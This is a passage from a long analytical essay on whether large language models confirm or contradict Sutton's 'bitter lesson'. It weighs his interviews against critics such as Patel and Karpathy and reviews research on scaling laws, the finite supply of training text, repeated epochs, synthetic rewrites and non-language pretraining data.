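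On the third premise, he agrees that language models will improve with more computation, but only "up to the limits of the Internet". He called them "a classic case of the bitter lesson" in some ways, meaning that adding human knowledge improves the models and feels good, as it did in chess, but that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. Quoted alone, the phrase sounds like an endorsement. He accepts that language models beat earlier methods but denies that this makes them the method that wins in the long run.

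He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. Language models can add a large and unexpected case to that record, but they don't guarantee that the lesson will continue to hold.

### Brooks's objection

Brooks rejected the second premise before most people had heard of language models. He thought human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work and was as necessary as before. He pointed to convolution, labelled data and the design of the network itself. For most machine learning problems in 2019, he wrote, someone had to devise a particular architecture and training regime. Engineers then had to analyse the trained network to build efficient chips for it, and a new problem could require new chips. He proposed that researchers should count everything a solution consumes, including human ingenuity and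 energy.

Defenders of the lesson can reply that the remaining choices are few and general compared with the ones they replaced. Sutton left the choice of method to designers. A translation rule for French adjectives is useless for sorting headlines, but the same kind of network can learn both to translate and to sort headlines. To build a model for finance, Bloomberg's engineers adapted the design and code of BLOOM instead of devising a new architecture, and they used published guidance to help choose the model's size. Li and colleagues adapted GPT-4 to each of eight financial datasets by changing the prompt. At least for text, Brooks's claim that most problems need their own architecture no longer holds.

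His points about data and cost have lasted better. Bloomberg's training set drew on decades of work by its analysts. On cost, Brooks warned in 2019 that only very large companies could pay for the computation some networks needed, and that progress in chips was slowing. GPT-3 followed GPT-2 by about 15 months and had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computation every 18 months, as in a popular version of Moore's law, cheaper computation would have covered less than a doubling in that time. Most of the increase had to come from spending more. Sutton explains the bitter lesson by the continuing fall in the price of computation, but growth that depends on larger budgets can stop much sooner.

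## The case that language models contradict the lesson

Sutton's own objection to language models concerns what they learn from more than what they cost. His argument in the September 2025 interview with Patel has five premises:

1. Text records what people said, not what happens in the world, so a network that learns to predict text learns to imitate people.
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.
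3. Without a goal, nothing makes one output right and another wrong, so imitation can't provide prior knowledge for later learning to build on.
4. The supply of human text is finite.
5. Systems that learn from experience, meaning from the consequences of their own actions, can get more data without people and will eventually overtake language models.

The premises about imitation and goals imply that language models are a poor foundation for intelligence, while the premises about supply and experience imply that language models will lose their lead. One can accept either conclusion without the other, and Patel more or less accepts the second.

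Even if all five premises are true, language models don't refute the bitter lesson. On Sutton's account, their developers ignore its advice, as the early chess and speech programmers did. If systems that learn from experience overtake language models, that will be another case in the lesson's favour. Language models would refute it only if they depended on human knowledge and still stayed ahead. Rogers comes closer to that view than Sutton does, because she attributes the success of language models to the scale of human data and thinks no method for language can do without it.

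### What a network learns from text

Patel suggested that a network could not predict trillions of tokens without forming a world model, a representation it can use to work out what will happen next. Sutton replied that the people who wrote the text have such a model, and that the network only mimics what they say. For example, many people have written that a cake without baking powder stays flat, so a language model gives that answer when asked. If the cake rises anyway, the model learns nothing from its mistake.

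For Sutton, a system makes a real prediction only if the outcome can surprise it. Patel pointed out that a language model will readily describe how a user might respond. Sutton agreed, but said the model would not change if the user responded differently. Patel also mentioned models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem, but Sutton didn't count this as learning. He was blunter in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. When the interviewer brought up memory and learning within a conversation, Sutton said, "Their weights [the network's parameters] never change."

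This complaint is about when a system learns, so it would also apply to a network that had learned entirely from its own experience, rather than from text, if its developers then froze its weights. Sutton is less strict in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which allows a system to adapt "by any means", including within its context, provided it responds to feedback from its environment.

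Sequoia Capital's interviewer also brought up Cursor, a code editor whose completion model does update its weights. Javed, Sutton's co-founder, accepted it as an example of continual learning, though an inefficient one. As he understands it, Cursor combines data from many users into a single update, so nobody can teach their own copy anything specific.

Sutton treats pretraining as a way of putting knowledge in because it happens before the model starts work. According to The Decoder, he says that designers program knowledge into current models at design time and that the models don't discover it. Pretraining is learning by the usual definition, but Sutton seems to count everything before a system starts work as part of its design. He told Patel that a language model learns from examples of what it should do, which "will never be available during its normal life".

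In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies that people who refuse to call a language model's representations a world model are defining the term by how they think such a model must arise, not by what it can do. He uses language models to learn about biology and history, and finds them flexible and coherent. He has a point about the term, but Silver and Sutton make a version of the objection that doesn't depend on how "world model" is defined. They argue that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, which an agent that only imitates people can't do.

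Sutton's premise is still too strong, because much text records what happened. A weather station's log is text, and predicting its next entry means predicting the weather. The same goes for laboratory measurements and the output of computer programs. But a network in pretraining can't choose to observe something nobody has observed, or act and see the result.

### Whether the model has a goal

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton objected that this "doesn't change the world", because predicting tokens has no influence on which ones arrive.

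Patel later answered that imitation is reinforcement learning over a very short period. The network guesses one token and gets a reward that depends on how good the guess was. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the network gives probability p to the token that actually came next, and a reinforcement learning procedure pays 1 for choosing that token and 0 for any other. The expected reward is then p, so the procedure changes the weights in the direction that increases p, written ∇p. Pretraining increases ln p instead, and

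∇ ln p = (1/p) ∇p.

At a single position, both methods push the weights in the same direction, but pretraining pushes harder when the network gave the right token a low probability, p. If p is 0.25, the push is four times as strong, and if p is 0.001, it is a thousand times as strong. A learner that had to guess a token with p of 0.001 would earn a reward only about once in a thousand attempts, while pretraining avoids this wait because the text supplies the right token.

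The comparison holds only for the first token. If the network guesses "Lyon" where the document has "Paris", pretraining continues with "Paris". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early mistake changes what follows and can ruin the rest of the attempt. Patel has shown that the two methods are closely related, but not that pretraining has a goal in Sutton's sense.

Patel had a better reply in the interview itself. He pointed out that a language model had recently reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton conceded that such models "can have a goal to find the proof" and that their developers had in some way given them that goal. He added that mathematics is a special case because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world must be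 learned.

That concession limits the premise to base models and models trained further only by imitation. A model trained with verifiable rewards has a goal, at least during training. Such rewards are also available outside mathematics, and Silver and Sutton themselves describe coding systems that run a program and learn from the result. Sutton can still argue that most of what people want from an agent can't be checked automatically. That was a reasonable point in 2025, but it may not hold if developers find ways to check more of those tasks.

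In the later interview, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that games and formal proofs come with known rules, and claimed that nobody in AI had built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. He half expected someone to find a counterexample, and his own paper with Silver cites one. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Javed immediately made the claim much harder to dismiss by narrowing it to systems that also discover their own abstractions, such as the idea of flying to another city, which covers thousands of smaller actions.

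### Whether imitation can be a starting point

Most of Sutton's critics reject his premise that imitation provides no prior knowledge. He argues that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there must be a truth to guess at. Reinforcement learning defines the right action as the one that brings reward, so one can check a guess against the reward. Pretraining offers no such check because it shows what somebody said without defining the right thing to say.

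This seems to confuse when a system acquires knowledge with when it has a use for it. Someone may learn Spanish for no particular reason and later move to Madrid. A later goal makes the earlier learning useful, and one can measure how useful. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks almost at random, so its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10⁵⁰, and it would never earn a first reward. Patel likewise argues that nobody could have trained a model by reinforcement learning alone to win Olympiad gold or write a working application.

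Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares what pretraining gives a model to what animals inherit. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay of 1 October 2025 that MarketNews reproduced, he writes that "pretraining is our crappy evolution". A foal can stand within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution has already shaped its brain and body. Researchers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy regards pretraining on the internet as one practical way to set billions of weights roughly right, so that reinforcement learning doesn't have to start from nothing.

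Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn from labelled examples, and he considers the bitter lesson correct, though more as an ideal to pursue. His analogy between pretraining and evolution is weak in one respect. Evolution tested inherited tendencies against the world, through survival and reproduction, while a sentence gets into the training data because someone wrote it and a filter kept it. He presumably allows for this difference by calling pretraining "crappy" evolution, and a poor starting point can still be far better than none.

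Sutton thinks copying could replace inheritance. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world again, but a digital agent could do it once and developers could then copy it. He expected this to matter much more than learning from people. He later told Sequoia Capital that copying would remove the need to keep retraining systems from the internet at enormous expense. That may be true for every agent after the first, but Karpathy asked how the first one gets started.

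Much of the interview with Patel was about children. Patel thought they learn by imitation at first. Sutton thought this was obviously false, because infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. He told Sequoia Capital that a pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the pupil which tongue movements produce the word. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its output consists of the same tokens as its training data. The example shows that language models learn differently from children, which few people dispute, but not that they learn worse.

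Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and process the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The disagreement is partly about what AI is for. If the aim is a machine that does law or chemistry, learning what others already know is much of the job.

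Sutton's defense of the premise is stronger when he argues from history. He told Patel that in every case of the bitter lesson researchers could have started with human knowledge and then added scalable methods, but that "it has always turned out to be bad". As in his essay, he blamed researchers' attachment to the approach they know, though this time he called this speculation. Javed described how this could happen at a large AI company. New methods would perform worse than existing ones at first, and a company that depends on its current product can't let that product get worse.

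Javed, however, doesn't seem to think pretraining is useless. He told Sequoia Capital that people can do as much of it as they like, and that the big disagreement is over letting a model learn after its release. He doubts that anyone could add this ability to an existing model, because the network has to learn from the beginning how to learn. But he was willing to imagine a new foundation model trained with the right algorithms. His position is compatible with nearly everything Patel and Karpathy say about starting points.

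### A forecast without a date

Sutton's verdict on language models became more balanced in tone but changed little in content. As The Tech reported from his MIT lecture in May 2026, he has called large-scale pretraining and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called them "both a positive example and a negative example of the bitter lesson". He considered them positive because they let researchers use far more computation by taking in the internet, and negative because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that fluent language makes up only 20 to 25 percent of intelligence.

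The positive part has already happened, but the negative part is mostly a prediction. Sutton told Patel it was "a sociological or industry question" whether systems that learn from experience would overtake language models. He expects they will, but he gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to test. Dates in this field tend to rest on intuition. When Patel later asked Karpathy why missing abilities such as continual learning should take a decade, rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy cited his intuition and about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

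A clear confirmation would be a system that starts with little or no human text, learns mainly from its own experience, and beats language models at a wide range of tasks using the same amount of computation. Its lead should also grow with more computation. A win in one game or one branch of mathematics would be weaker evidence, because Sutton's claim is about intelligence in general.

Researchers could test the forecast by giving the same reinforcement learning to two networks, only one of them pretrained on human text, and repeating the comparison with more and more compute. If the pretrained network's advantage shrinks towards nothing, human text has only saved time, as built-in knowledge did in chess. If the advantage stays the same or grows, that is evidence against the forecast, and the lesson has an important exception. With little compute, the network without pretraining would learn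 nothing, so the test would have to be very large or use simple tasks.

The most likely outcome may be that a network pretrained on text learns from experience for years and outperforms everything else. Sutton would credit the experience, while his critics would credit the pretraining. Patel expects the first human-level systems to be developed in roughly this way. He also thinks that a method that needs no initial knowledge will probably beat them later, and that its inventors, possibly AI systems, will follow Sutton's vision.

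He defends language models as an intermediate step by borrowing a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Coal and oil are finite, but no society could have gone directly from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. So a finite supply of text doesn't show that using it was a mistake. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the limited supply alone that language models are a dead end. But the comparison also supports Sutton's argument, because industries that grew up around fossil fuels have been slow to give them up, and Sutton expects the same kind of lock-in among AI researchers.

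In the same essay Patel states Sutton's case in terms of computation, perhaps more clearly than Sutton did. Most of a language model's computation goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing from that. Even in training it needs the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. When the reward depends only on whether the model passes or fails a task, it provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals learn from everything they see and hear, not just from outcomes. If the lesson favours methods that make the best use of computation, these are real faults in language models, whatever one thinks about goals. Patel suggests that a model might learn to fine-tune itself on what it observes, though he has heard that the simplest versions don't work well.

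### The programme of learning from experience

Sutton describes his alternative in a 2025 paper with David Silver, a former student who led the work on AlphaGo. They divide recent AI into eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with exact rewards, but it didn't carry over to open-ended tasks. The era of human data produced systems with broader abilities, but in exchange researchers largely gave up systems that discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton say that an era of experience is imminent and will combine that breadth with discovery.

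Their example is a health assistant that would follow a user's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device for months or years, and adapt as it went. A typical chatbot, by contrast, answers one question about sleep and retains little or nothing for the next conversation. The assistant would learn from measurements such as resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would use a world model to predict how each might affect the user's sleep and heart rate, then correct the model based on the results.

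Silver and Sutton object to expert ratings because the expert judges the advice before anyone has followed it. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. People could still take part in an experience-based system, for instance by saying whether a cake tasted good, because they would be reporting a consequence of the recipe. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

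The paper is more favorable to language models than Sutton's interview five months later. Silver and Sutton write that the transition may already have begun, even for these models, and that current technology with the right algorithms is a powerful enough foundation. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached the silver medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof therefore learned from human data before it learned from experience, which is the order Patel and Karpathy recommend.

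"Welcome to the Era of Experience" claimed in April 2025 that progress driven solely by supervised learning from human data was "demonstrably slowing". Language models have improved a great deal since, but developers have also added more reinforcement learning, so the improvement is weak evidence for or against the claim.

Silver and Sutton observe that agents can't speed up physical experience at will, since a new drug still needs trials that take time. They welcome this as a natural brake on how fast AI could improve itself, but it also weakens the programme as support for the bitter lesson. A Go program can always use more computation to play more games against itself, while a user of the health assistant sleeps about 365 nights a year however much computation is available. In the physical world, more experience requires more robots, more users or more time.

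Simulation would get around this, but Sutton distrusts simulators that people build because he thinks the world is far too complex for them. Javed proposes that an agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it whenever it turns out to be wrong. If that works with the amount of experience a real agent can get, computation becomes useful again, because more of it lets the agent practise more in its simulator. The premise that experience will overtake text depends heavily on this working.

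Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to attempt it. A central obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before when it trains on something new. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving each weight its own learning speed, which the network would also learn, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. His group's continual backprop algorithm keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training reduces the variety the network started with. Sutton also wants the network to form its own abstractions and plan with them.

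The founders want a network with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is currently impossible, since storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton calculates that, at the rate of improvement in computing he usually assumes, a version that needs 2,000 watts today would reach the target in ten years. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones before they do better. That may be true, but it means that poor early results would be weak evidence against them.

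Silver has founded a separate company, Ineffable Intelligence, with the similar but broader aim of building a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

### The work that experts still do

If Sutton is right about language models, their developers should have to keep going back to people for material, and to some extent they do. Patel describes the environments for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as "human furnished playgrounds" that teach skills the developers have chosen. Labelbox, which sponsored Patel's interview with Sutton, also advertises realistic training environments that draw on "a massive network of subject-matter experts". The advertisement shows that Labelbox sees demand for such work, but not how much laboratories spend on it or how much their models gain from it.

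Javed argues that this dependence on experts is a bottleneck. If someone wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, domain experts would first have to work out what training data it needs. He is also sure that engineers working on self-driving cars that learn largely in simulation had to build the simulator, find where it differed from real roads and correct it, probably several times.

How far this supports Sutton depends on what the experts write. A written solution gives the model one demonstration to imitate, while a problem with a reliable check gives it something to practise on. Such a problem is closer to the rules of Go than to an axiom in Cyc, in that more computation allows more practice with no further work from the expert. If a problem takes five hours to write and the model attempts it 640 times during training, twice the computation allows 1,280 attempts for the same five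 hours of work.

The benefit ends, however, once the model solves a problem on every attempt, because it then learns no more from that problem than from one it always fails. Someone then has to write a harder problem, and fewer people can do so as models improve. Rising payments to experts would therefore fit Sutton's account, but they could also mean that each hour of expert work has become more valuable because the model can get more practice out of it. A better measure is how much improvement a laboratory gets from an hour of expert work as computation grows. Sutton's forecast holds for language models only if that figure levels off. If models learn to write and check their own problems, the figure should rise, and the experts' share of the work would shrink much as the share of human proofs did in AlphaProof.

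## How far computation can replace human text

Pretraining needs both computation and text, but only computation keeps getting much cheaper. Part of the dispute over language models therefore depends on how much a model still improves when its developers use more computation but the supply of human text stays the same, which researchers can measure. The sooner the improvement stops, the stronger Sutton's case that human knowledge will hold language models back.

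### The Chinchilla formula

The usual starting point is a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text. They used the results to build a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

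E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It isn't zero, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, and a bigger network doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. The 2022 paper gives E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28. The parameter term is then 406.4/(10¹²)^0.34, or about 0.034, and the data term is 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28, or about 0.084. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so using ten times the parameters takes as much computation as using ten times the text. The extra text lowers the loss by 0.040, whereas the extra parameters lower it by 0.018, and even an infinitely large network would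 lower it by only 0.034.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and the formula fitted them badly. The paper had rounded b down from 0.2849, which matters when D is in the trillions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The new estimates are 1.8172 for E, 482.01 for A, 2085.43 for B, 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b. They change the example considerably:

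| Constants | Parameter term | Data term | Gain from 10× parameters | Gain from 10× text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| 2024 re-fit | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

With the corrected constants, text loses its advantage. The last row is a tie because 15 tokens per parameter is close to the optimum of about 20 in the re-fit, and when a developer has divided a budget well, spending a little more on either input brings a similar gain. The tie doesn't last if text stays at 15 trillion tokens. A second tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by 0.008, and a third would lower it by less than 0.004. Even an infinitely large network would remove only about half of the loss above E.

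This supports the wide reading of the bitter lesson, on which any lasting dependence on human knowledge is a weakness, but less strongly than the 2022 constants did. The example also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the networks used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold under three ways of counting the networks' parameters, which eases doubts about those counts but does not show that the formula holds at much larger scales.

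The formula has another weakness when text is scarce. It counts every token as new, even if the network has already seen it. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that it therefore can't represent overfitting, in which a network fits its training text so closely that it predicts other text worse. They add a term that rises with the size of the network and falls with the amount of distinct text. If they are right, the original formula overestimates the benefit of enlarging a network while its text stays the same.

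### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index. It puts the index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Its central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on, and that developers can get three to five times as much use from that portion by repeating it. The result is equivalent to roughly 400 trillion tokens of new text.

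The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would need the whole stock after about four years. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as the median date and 2026 to 2032 as the likely range. The date would come about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

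The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...*, a report on Sutton's views, still gives the same range of dates, with a stock of around 300 trillion tokens. New writing won't change those dates much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla formula, four times the computation requires about twice as much text.

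Private text might ease the shortage of training data. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, a post republished by the nonprofit OpenMined, Andrew argues that language models have used only a tiny fraction of what people have digitised, because most of it sits in hospitals, companies and other institutions. He compares 180 zettabytes of digital data with the 100 to 200 terabytes used in training. The comparison is unreliable because he puts the ratio at over a million in one place and over a billion in another, and because much of the stored data isn't text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy.

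Andrew also estimates how much computation it would take to do without human text. He writes that reproducing what evolution and culture have learned might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²⁶ for a current model. If computation doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 120 years. Evolution wasn't an efficient search for intelligence, so a well-designed learner might need far fewer operations. But a method that works better only after a century of growth in computation would be little use to anyone choosing between text and experience now.

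### Training longer on the same text

The simplest way to use more computation on a fixed body of text is to train on it repeatedly. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four epochs, or passes through the text, worked nearly as well as training on new text, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) recounts. After that the returns fell quickly. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff's team estimated that repetition could at most match the effect of having three to fifteen times the original text.

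Muennighoff's formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. Kim and colleagues found that they eventually do, and note that Muennighoff's team acknowledged the problem in its 2023 paper and left most of the overfitted runs out of its calculation. Muennighoff's team had recommended using extra computation for more passes with a smaller network. After correcting for the harm, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends a larger network and fewer passes at high levels of computation.

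Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. The lowest loss they reached with the standard method was 3.75. More passes over the text or more parameters eventually raised the loss, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first strengthened weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and so makes it less likely to memorise its training text. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Next they trained several networks on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the loss would reach 3.17 with infinitely many networks of infinite size.

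The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. By this estimate, unlimited computation makes 200 million tokens as useful as about a billion. Much of the gain doesn't depend on extrapolating to infinity, since five of the 1.4-billion-parameter networks together already did as well as the standard method would with nearly four times as much text. The advantage was about the same in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Leading developers use thousands of times more text, so the factor of five may not hold for them. If it did, it would equal about two years of growth in training sets at the 2.4-fold annual rate.

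Weight decay and averaging contain no knowledge of language or the world. They turn computation into better predictions without more work from people, which meets the narrow reading's requirement for a general method. On the wide reading, however, a lasting dependence on people remains, and it can now be measured. Even with every method Kim's team tried, lowering the loss below 3.17 would have required more text.

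### Text that models write

Developers can also have a model write new training text, which is already common. The Next Web reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it doesn't occur when developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

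The most common form of synthetic text is a rewrite, in which a model restates a human document in another style. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how many rewrites to use, counting the computation needed to produce them as part of the training total. They first tested plentiful web text with rewrites by SmolLM2, a small model from outside the project. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent in the smallest training runs to 32 percent in the largest, which used 10²² operations. That run produced a 22-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on human text alone.

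The new model probably learned some of its mathematics and code from human writing outside the experiment's web text, by way of SmolLM2, even though computation seems to be replacing human text here. SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including better mathematics and code than that web text, and for those two subjects the best share of rewrites eventually reached 100 percent.

The second experiment removes most of this problem. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text alone. It had the same number of parameters as the model they wanted to improve. They then taught it to follow instructions, using 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model. These documents totaled 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much outside knowledge. The rewriter turned the web text into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and lists of questions and answers.

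Adding these rewrites gave a lower loss than repetition at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent with enough computation for three passes through the original text to 71 percent with enough for 24. Repetition did slightly better on question-answering tests up to six passes. Roberts and colleagues compared rewriting only with repetition, so it is unclear whether rewriting would also beat averaging several networks.

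This experiment fits Rogers's view that synthetic text improves form but not content, since a table made from a web page contains the same facts. But her conclusion that it can't relieve the shortage doesn't follow, because the network learned more from the same content in its new form. On the narrow reading, the result supports the lesson, since rewriting became more useful as computation grew. On the wide reading, it supports the lesson less strongly, because the rewriter still needed its 5 billion tokens of human text.

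### Data without language

The wide reading would gain most support from training data that doesn't derive from human writing. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule, which depends only on each cell's neighbours. Lee's team used a 12 by 12 grid with ten possible values per cell, and drew each rule from a small neural network with random weights. They trained language models to predict how the patterns would develop, then trained them on ordinary text. They hoped the models could learn to infer hidden rules and keep track of distant events before seeing any text.

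Lee and colleagues reported that training on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by up to 6 percent in the main experiments. Some models also learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. They hope eventually to do all pretraining on synthetic data and then teach a model language from a small, carefully chosen collection.

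Stern and colleagues' results make that hope look much less realistic. They repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4 percent improvement. But when they started the networks with smaller random values in the layer that represents tokens, ordinary training improved so much that the gap closed. They also suspected that earlier studies had put ordinary text at a disadvantage by resetting part of the training process after the first stage. In their tests, that reset raised the final loss when both stages used text.

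Stern's team then gave every method the same amount of computation, testing cellular automata, nested brackets, a synthetic language about looking up values, and computer code. None beat using all the computation on natural text. When only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them gave a lower loss than training on any of the synthetic data. Adding synthetic training without taking computation away from text helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, but the benefit disappeared by a billion. The networks also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training on language began.

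These experiments used small networks. Mixing such data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the networks' predictions of text. A better source of data may exist, but for now the most promising evidence that computation could replace human text from the start comes from a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. This does little to support either reading, because the narrow reading never required developers to avoid human text, and the wide reading still lacks a working alternative for language.

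### The big world hypothesis

Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether synthetic data was a general method that exploits computation. He said no and called it "just a big mistake". He based this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. He considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent can therefore have only a rough approximation of the world, which it has to keep adjusting to the part it is in.

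Sutton thinks synthetic data fails because the program that generates it is small and so describes a small world. He told his interviewers that he cared what they were thinking, and that no program could generate data about that. Javed objects instead that people still have to choose the data, so the supply of experts limits the method.

Lee's cellular automata test Javed's objection, because nobody looked at the patterns before the networks trained on them. A program compressed each pattern with gzip, a common file-compression tool, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size, which removed the most repetitive patterns. People did choose gzip and the threshold. Simpler patterns also worked better for code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. But the researchers learned this by training networks and comparing the results, which a program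 could also do.

People can let a machine sort the data, but that doesn't make the data worth having. Gzip measures how hard a pattern is to compress, not how much a model can learn about language from it, and in Stern's tests the patterns that passed weren't worth the computation. Javed could fairly say that this happens when nobody who understands the task chooses the data.

Kim's team provide a better counterexample. They trained a network with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens and had it generate text without any prompt. They then trained a new network of the same size from scratch on the original and generated text together. It reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of that size trained on the original text alone. The team suggest that the new network in effect combines what two networks with different random starts have learned.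 Nobody wrote prompts or judged the output, so the procedure could continue if all the engineers went on vacation, as Javed imagines.

Rewriting lies between these cases. People wrote four instructions, and Roberts's formula then used small training runs to predict a good proportion of rewritten text for larger ones. The same four instructions could serve for 5 billion tokens or 5 trillion, whereas every new fact in Cyc needed more human work. Javed is right that people still make decisions, but on the narrow reading this matters only if the number of decisions has to grow with the computation.

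These examples weaken Javed's objection more than Sutton's. Kim's second network learned more from 200 million tokens than the first did, but it learned nothing about events that the tokens didn't mention. Training on the rewrites has the same limit. As The Next Web notes, Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning can use those checks as a training signal.

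The big world hypothesis doesn't show that synthetic data is a mistake. The internet is also tiny compared with the world, yet training on it has been very useful. Experience is limited too. A single robot sees far less of the world than people have described in writing, and any simulator it learned would also be a rough approximation. But a robot can discover things nobody has written down by acting where its predictions fail, whereas generating synthetic text from a fixed collection can't reveal such things, however much computation it uses.

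## Whether language models will repeat the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go first from people's games and then from its own. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from its own games and beat every earlier version. If language models took the same step, they would no longer depend on human text, and Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will win would look much stronger. This is most likely to happen in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers much as it can score a finished game.

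### What AlphaGo Zero did without

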